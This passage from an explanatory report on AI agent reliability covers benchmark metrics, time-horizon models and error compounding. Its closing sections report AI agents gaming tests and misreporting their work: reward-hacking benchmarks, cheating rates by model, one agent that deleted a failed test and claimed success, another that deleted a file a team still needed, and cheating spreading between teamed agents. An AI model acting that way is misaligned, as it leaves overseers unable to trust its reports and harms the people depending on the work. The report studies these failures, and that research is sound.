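| Average severity of those runs | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.60 |

On calibration, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was off by an average of 67 percentage points, compared with 11 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination also improved here, unlike on GAIA. One possible reason is that the simulated customer's reactions give the agent a clue about whether the work is going well.

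Violations also fell sharply. Calculating how many of the remaining ones were serious requires the number of runs. The study's design calls for five runs per task, but the percentages in the table fit three runs of each of 26 tasks, or 78 in all. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, matches 62 successes out of 78, but no whole number of successes out of 130, the total for five runs per task, rounds to 79.5%.

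On that reading, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five runs. Since the average severity of those violations was 0.60, one or two of them must have been serious, which is roughly 1% to 3% of all runs. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 runs, and by the same reasoning 20 to 30 of those violations were serious. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores imply about two violations, both minor.

The newest models commit far fewer serious violations, but 78 runs are too few to show that they are rare. Even an agent with none in 78 independent runs could plausibly have a true rate of 3% or 4%. At that rate, an airline that handled 1,000 such conversations a day would face 30 or 40 serious violations daily. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and customers may not notice a refund that is too generous.

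### How solid is the conclusion?

Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare directly. Claude 3 Haiku failed 83% of tasks but still scored 0.69 for reliability, so later models had much less room to improve on the reliability scale. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the error rate fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller by this measure than when comparing the raw gains of 0.16 and 63 percentage points.

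Two other choices make the overall gain look small. The average leaves out safety, which is sensible for the reason above, but safety scores on τ-bench rose from 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.96 for GPT-5.5. Two-ninths of the overall score also comes from handling tool errors and changed data formats, where many older models already scored close to the maximum.

The weights also affect comparisons between models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same on overall reliability (0.79 and 0.78), but GPT-5.5 is much better calibrated and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more consistent. A company that needs the same answer every time should prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, regardless of the overall scores.

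An open reviewer of the earlier draft on PREreview objected that the study offers no principled way to choose weights for a particular use. The reviewer also asked whether the metrics overlap, which would make the average count the same strength twice. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has the best calibration in the table above and nearly the worst consistency, which suggests that at least these two metrics are fairly separate.

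The sample of 26 tasks is also very small. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so GPT-5.5's advantage in outcome consistency is a single task. The large changes in calibration and violations since Claude 3 Haiku are much harder to attribute to chance.

The number is so small because the researchers dropped 24 faulty tasks, identified by an earlier audit, from the original 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists the problems, which include answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy forbade it. Such errors can make an agent look unreliable, because one that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident if the key is wrong. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% for accuracy and 0.56 for predictability on all 50 tasks, but 71.8% and 0.78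 on the 26 sound ones.

GAIA had a different problem, which was that agents could find the correct answers in a folder they had access to and in online copies of the benchmark. Princeton removed access to both for the final version of the study, which also reports that GPT-5.5 was no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. That is hard to reconcile with their overall scores of 0.79 and 0.72. Princeton may be comparing GPT-5.5 with a second version of GPT-5.2 that it also tested, which used more reasoning.

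The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark. Developers improve reliability largely through the scaffold, by adding retries, automatic checks and points where a person must approve an action. A good product might therefore be considerably more reliable than the same model was in the study.

The benchmarks also give too little credit for caution. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent behaves reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the problem to a person. On GAIA, that agent would score zero, the same as one that invented an answer. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, which is stricter than GAIA's scoring.

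According to the Princeton study, evidence about reliability goes out of date when the model or the software around it changes. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On VIALS-AA, which covers models as recent as Gemini 4 Carbon, consistency still differed widely.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Some people conclude that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because models will become reliable once they are capable enough.

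An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that already does a narrow job almost perfectly therefore cannot be very inconsistent at it.

The same formula explains how Claude 3 Haiku could match Gemini 3.5 Flash's outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA. Haiku failed nearly every task every time, and at its accuracy of 12.9%, its score could not have been lower than 0.55. A model that improves from 13% to 80% accuracy passes through a middle range where much more inconsistency is possible. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but low accuracy may account for part of the pattern.

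Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make most of their metrics unnecessary, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, those with similar accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro is only three percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA, and it has a discrimination score of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for Flash. A company that planned to send doubtful answers to its staff would do much better with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

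The reply is even stronger for robustness and severity. An agent could answer every benchmark question correctly and still fail when customers phrase the same questions differently. Capability makes destructive failures less frequent but does not limit the damage when one happens.

### Why METR's data look different

METR's results seem to support the optimists. METR reports that time horizons at 50% and 80% success have followed similar trends. For most of OpenAI's leading models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon was between four and seven times the 80% horizon, and the ratio showed no clear trend. The ratio was higher for Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly 11.

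The two horizons rise together if the steepness of METR's curve, β, stays the same:

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/β)

In that case, success on any fixed task improves a great deal. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks, and that a newer model with the same β and a 27-hour horizon will succeed on 93%. Someone who gave both models the same one-hour tasks would be right to call the newer one more reliable in the everyday sense.

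A fixed 80% threshold may be too strict, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An alternative measure is the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than the people METR timed. For GPT-5, this was about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. In data up to late 2025, this length doubled about every two months, compared with about every seven months for the 50% horizon. By this measure, reliability has been improving faster than capability.

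But the measure is very unstable when the curves for people and models are almost parallel. For Claude Opus 4.5 it came to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would have been 36 minutes. That assumption is reasonable, since METR considers its human results weak, partly because participants had limited incentives to succeed. The comparison shows that people are unreliable too, but it cannot yet establish whether models are more or less reliable than people on long tasks.

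METR's trend and Princeton's finding are compatible because METR counts successes, while most of Princeton's metrics describe the pattern of successes and failures. METR's horizon doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same tasks from one that succeeds equally often but at random, although the first would have much higher outcome consistency.

The difference matters most when someone has to find the failures. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 one-hour jobs, and a better model cuts the failures from 34 to seven. If the new model is no better at recognising its own mistakes, staff still have to check all 100 jobs. They will find one mistake in every 14 jobs instead of one in every three. The company is better off because it has fewer mistakes to repair, but each one takes more checking to find.

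Many users will also give a better model harder work. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, just as GPT-5 did on tasks of about two hours. A team that always delegates the longest jobs its agent can manage may therefore see no drop in the failure rate, and each failure will involve much more work.

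## Why does a small error rate matter so much on long tasks?

An agent that makes a mistake on only one step in 100 will probably fail a task of 100 steps. If all n steps have to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(task) = p × p × … × p = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the 99.9% agent's chance drops to 37%, and the 99% agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

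The same formula also gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of completing a 34-step task. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can hide progress, because a rise from 98% to 99% looks minor on them but roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish.

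The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that any error makes the whole task fail. Neither assumption holds exactly for real agents, but the formula is a useful baseline.

### The half-life model

METR measures task length in human working time, which doesn't come in countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, adapts the formula by assuming a constant hazard. This means that for every minute a human would need, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal error, however far it has already come. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving each time the task grows by a fixed length. That length is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon, H:

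P(success) = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the time the task takes a human. Setting the left side to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = H × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The multiplier is 0.32 for 80% success, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of it.

Ord's model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

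Kinniment and colleagues found a 27-hour horizon for the best public models. Under the half-life model, that would imply horizons of about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%. Nobody has measured the last two figures, and their accuracy depends on how accurate the half-life model is.

The model also implies a long wait for high reliability. Each extra nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten, and recovering the original length takes 3.3 doublings. Ord estimated two years per nine when horizons were doubling every seven months. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, each nine would take about one year.

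### How well does the model fit?

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long, or about 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25 minutes, which is 0.18 times as long. This result alone doesn't refute the model, because the 95% confidence interval that tdko reports for the 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes.

But other models also have shorter 80% horizons, relative to their 50% horizons, than a constant hazard predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times shorter. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut some recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 20% and slightly raised their 80% horizons. Even a 20% cut to GPT-5's 50% horizon would raise the ratio of its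 80% horizon to its 50% horizon only to about 0.23, still below the predicted ratio of about one third.

One likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent can never solve 11% of tasks of any length and has a constant hazard on the rest. It must then succeed on 90% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which restricts it to very short tasks, but on only 56% of the rest to reach 50% overall. The ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon falls to about 0.18, as it did for GPT-5, even though the hazard never changes during any task.

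METR's repeated runs are good evidence that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds of success on every task near its 50% horizon, and its six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of those tasks. In METR's data, this happened on about two-thirds of them.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this range, so a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way.

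The flat stretch is also a problem for the conversions above. According to the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails ten times as often on 23-minute tasks as on 2.3-minute ones. But if agents find those tasks about equally hard, they should fail at similar rates on both.

### The 99% horizon is mostly guesswork

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number, k:

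P(success) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the early stages becomes less likely to fail. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6.

METR's logistic curve fits the data about equally well. The table applies all three curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The Weibull and logistic columns use GPT-5's ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons, which corresponds to a Weibull k of about 0.67.

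| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | METR's logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves are constructed to give the same horizon at 80% success, and their horizons are still close at 90%, but at 99.9% one curve's horizon is four times as long as the other's. In Ord's comparison, which uses curves fitted to the data, the horizons already differ by a factor of twenty at 99%. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, and probably shorter than the half-life model suggests.

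METR has too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, and at a 99% success rate, a single broken task in 100 would double an agent's apparent failure rate. It therefore doesn't report 99% horizons, though it expects them to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons.

Errors in the human times add uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. The half-life model's 23 minutes could then be anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes. The growth trend is much more robust, since doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

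### Do agents become safer or riskier as they go?

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot establish Ord's revised view. Under that view, an agent that had got far into a long task could probably finish it. But the long tasks that an agent completes are disproportionately the easy ones, so the average hazard appears to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within every task. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

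Repeated runs can show whether the hazard, or the risk of failure at each moment, differs between tasks or falls during them. If each task has a constant hazard, but some tasks have a higher one than others, four successes in four runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes in four runs should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. If the hazard fell during tasks, the four-run horizon would be even shorter.

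The actual reduction is smaller. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. On Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

Zhao's estimates show no sign of a falling hazard for any model. They suggest a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data. But in the newer data, the evidence for a rise disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed while being timed. The method also assumes that a long task is a longer version of a short one. If long tasks are instead harder for AI per minute, the results would look the same as if the hazard rose during each task.

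To settle the question, researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with a very simple task.

### Models that err after seeing their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a plan, as opposed to making one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

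Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

The researchers suspected two causes. The growing length of the conversation might confuse the model, or its own earlier mistakes might lead it to make more. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong.

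Both causes reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

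Self-conditioning starts only after a first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of success on a task where any error means failure. It matters on tasks where an agent could still recover, because the agent is most likely to make another mistake just when it needs to fix one.

Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier answers from the conversation helped, but telling the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Since today's leading agents reason before they act, self-conditioning in this simple form is probably less of a problem for them. However, Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA.

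Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. Those per-step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.95%, would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary benchmark, yet GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

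These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is an artificial test, since an agent with a calculator could do it easily. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but far from sufficient for long real-world work.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) extends this kind of test to more tasks, with 10,664 runs, and compares three descriptions of how success falls with task length: a constant percentage loss per step (as in p^n), a straight line, and a sudden threshold. The constant percentage loss fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The rate of loss depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model, so an agent's half-life on one kind of work may be a poor guide to its half-life on another.

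The other eight combinations showed a threshold or cliff pattern, in which strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. A company that tested such an agent only on shorter tasks would not see this failure.

### Recovery and checkpoints

In real work, many errors are not fatal. A programmer who makes a typing mistake sees an error message and fixes it. If an agent errs on a fraction e of its steps, and notices and repairs a fraction r of those errors, the chance of finishing becomes

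P(task) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and 90% of those errors are repaired, one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error. The repairs raise its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%, as much as a tenfold cut in its error rate would.

People may keep going longer than agents partly because they recover better from earlier mistakes. In METR's original data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure per minute had stayed constant, their success rate would have been about 6% at 12 hours, but it was more than 20%. Ord suggests better error correction as a possible explanation, though he notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker participants could produce the same pattern.

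Checkpoints help an agent that cannot notice its own errors. Suppose a tester divides the 100 steps into ten blocks of ten, checks the work after each block, and lets the agent redo a failed block once. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a block succeeds 90.4% of the time on the first try and 99.1% with the retry. The whole task then succeeds 91% of the time (0.991^10), for about 10% more work. If the tester checked only at the end and allowed one complete restart, the task would succeed 60% of the time.

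This calculation optimistically assumes that the check catches every error and that the agent can undo a failed block. For code, tests can often catch the errors, and saved copies can often restore the earlier version. But if an agent emails 10,000 customers, a check afterward is too late because the emails can't be unsent.

### Who needs every success, and who needs only one?

The effect of a small error rate also depends on whether the user needs every attempt to succeed (pass^k) or only one (pass@k), and the difference grows with the number of attempts. If a service fails on 1% of requests, its chance of handling 300 requests without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If an agent looking for a flaw in a piece of software has a 1% chance of finding one on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

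Searching for software flaws suits this approach because an agent can often check a suspected flaw by running the program to see whether it crashes. The work is also easy to divide among many copies of an agent, which is why METR doesn't count a search through a huge text as a long task. An agent with a short time horizon may therefore still be good at finding flaws in a large body of code.

Retrying has limits. If an agent has no chance of finding a particular flaw, 300 attempts are no better than one. An attacker can get around this by trying other programs, since a flaw in any of them may be enough, but a company has to protect the specific software it runs. False alarms also waste time when checking is slow. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would need about 23,000 attempts on average to complete a 1,000-step task, unless completed steps can be checked and saved along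 the way.

Unreliability therefore does little to prevent misuse when an attacker can easily retry in private and tell when an attempt has worked. It protects better when mistakes have consequences for the attacker. For example, an agent breaking into a live network might alert the defenders with one clumsy action, and they could then shut it out. If each action has a 1% chance of being detected, a break-in that takes 100 actions goes unnoticed only 37% of the time.

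## Why do systems that solve hard problems fail at easier ones?

People and AI systems find different tasks hard partly because they learn from different things. Children learn to read a clock by practising on clocks. A model that wins medals in mathematics has trained on far more mathematics than a person could work through in a lifetime, but perhaps on very few clocks.

Uneven practice is one of several proposed causes. Others include scoring rules that reward guessing, random variation between runs, and instructions that leave out things a person would already know. Agents also sometimes pass a test by cheating, which is a different problem from making a mistake.

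### Training favours answers that a program can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and the developers adjust the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

Training a model by scoring its attempts works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run tests on the code. The program can score millions of attempts quickly. No such test exists for a research plan, so developers need people to score it, which is slow, or another model, which may miss the same errors. Models should therefore improve faster at mathematics and programming than at tasks that require judgment.

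METR's results fit this explanation, since models did much worse on its judgment tasks than on tasks that a program can check. But the two kinds of task differ in other ways too, and researchers may be better at noticing progress that a program can measure.

Using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before answering can apparently also fix elementary weaknesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't receive the individual letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, which the company had trained to reason in this way, spelled out the word and reliably counted one D.

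Errors in reading clocks are harder to explain. A program can check a clock reading as easily as a sum, yet models still misread many of the clocks on ClockBench. A checkable answer helps only if developers include the task, or a similar enough one, in training. Uneven training also doesn't explain why a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

### Why models guess

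A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in how models learn from text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper connects writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones:

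error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

The symbol means "at least about", because the full formula subtracts two terms that are usually small. The link exists because a model can avoid writing false statements only if it can distinguish them from true ones. For example, every person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and no pattern connects people with their dates. A model that cannot distinguish the correct date from the others will usually write a wrong one.

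For facts such as birthdays, the paper predicts an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning comes from an old statistical method. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all.

The prediction applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers could then train it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and a model that always gave that answer would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to train models this way, because most benchmarks reward guessing.

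Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. If each error instead loses three points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks specify a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

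| Threshold | Points lost per error | Average score, 30% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can reliably answer 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, one model answers "I don't know" while the other guesses and gets 12 right. Under ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the guessing model wins by 72 to 60 despite giving 28 false answers. If each wrong answer loses three points, the guessing model scores −12 and the other still scores 60.

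Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who wants to top those rankings has a clear reason to build a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

This is a good argument about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules to measure the change in hallucination rate. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves the expected score whenever a search finds nothing useful.

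The incentive to guess also doesn't explain some failures. A model could guess to gain points and still report low confidence when asked how sure it is. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps developers don't reward accurate ratings either, but that would be another gap in training.

### Identical requests, different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely next token. The AI company Thinking Machines explains this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

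The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A forum summary with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first, 10^20 minus 10^20, and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

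A server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its calculations differently for large and small batches, which changes the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines found that changes in batch size cause more of this variation than the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel calculations finish, which many engineers had blamed.

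The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward builds on that choice. *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. For an agent, a different word in a search query can lead to different search results and then a different plan.

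Engineers can fix this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, as Thinking Machines demonstrated. The fix would make failures easier to reproduce and investigate, but it wouldn't make the model more accurate. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a task might then always succeed with one wording of the request and always fail with another that differs by a comma.

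Varied answers can also all be correct, as these 80 could have been. Variation causes failures only when the model is already close to the boundary between a right answer and a wrong one, and it doesn't explain why a strong model would be near that boundary on an easy question.

### What the instructions leave out

Kalai and colleagues describe errors that nobody can detect from the request and the answer alone. In an example similar to theirs, a customer asks a telephone company for help with a "phone", which may mean a mobile or a landline. If 80% of customers who write "phone" mean a mobile, an agent that always assumes a mobile will misunderstand one in five, however capable it is. The agent could ask which they mean, but most benchmarks give no credit for a clarifying question or for "I don't know".

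An employee would often already know the answer from last week's meeting or a glance at the customer's account. Employees also know many things that nobody thinks to write in a request, such as which files belong to another team. The maintainers who rejected AI-written code that had passed its tests often objected that it broke conventions, which the tests didn't cover.

Missing context probably explains part of the gap between benchmarks and real jobs, because METR and other testers deliberately write tasks that need no knowledge of a project's history. People also work more slowly when they are new to a project. The evidence is mostly indirect, though, and a better test would give the same agent the same job with and without the background information.

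None of this helps explain the misread clocks or the miscounted letters, where the model had everything it needed in the question.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. If a test checks that a program returns 7 when given 3, an agent can write a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3 and leave the rest of the program broken. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because the scoring program gives an undetected trick the same reward as honest work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must therefore design training tasks carefully.

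Training tends to remove ordinary mistakes because they usually lower an agent's score, but a successful cheat raises it. A more capable agent may also be better at finding ways to cheat. Cheating makes failure look like success, so an agent could have an excellent pass^k while cheating on every run.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tasks that contain opportunities to cheat. Its comparison of two related DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning makes cheating more common. According to a summary in Paper Notes' *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. In 72% of the cheating episodes across all models, the agent explicitly justified the cheating in its written reasoning. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because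 they couldn't solve those honestly.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes results from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
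| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance, and ability alone can't explain it, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

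Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent may have been cheating, or it may have lacked the context to understand that the file mattered to someone else.

Asking the agent afterward may not settle the question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

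Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results for three OpenAI models, each run 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol in between. These rates are too close to rank with 475 runs per model. AISI attributes much of the variation between models to training techniques, including alignment training, and not just to capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

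Testers choose scenarios that tempt agents to cheat, so these rates don't indicate how often agents cheat at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170 sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

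### Can cheating spread between agents?

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

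Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which marked code that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat could influence other agents in two ways. It shows them a method that works, and it suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both:

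- A single sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, with no example to copy. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence.
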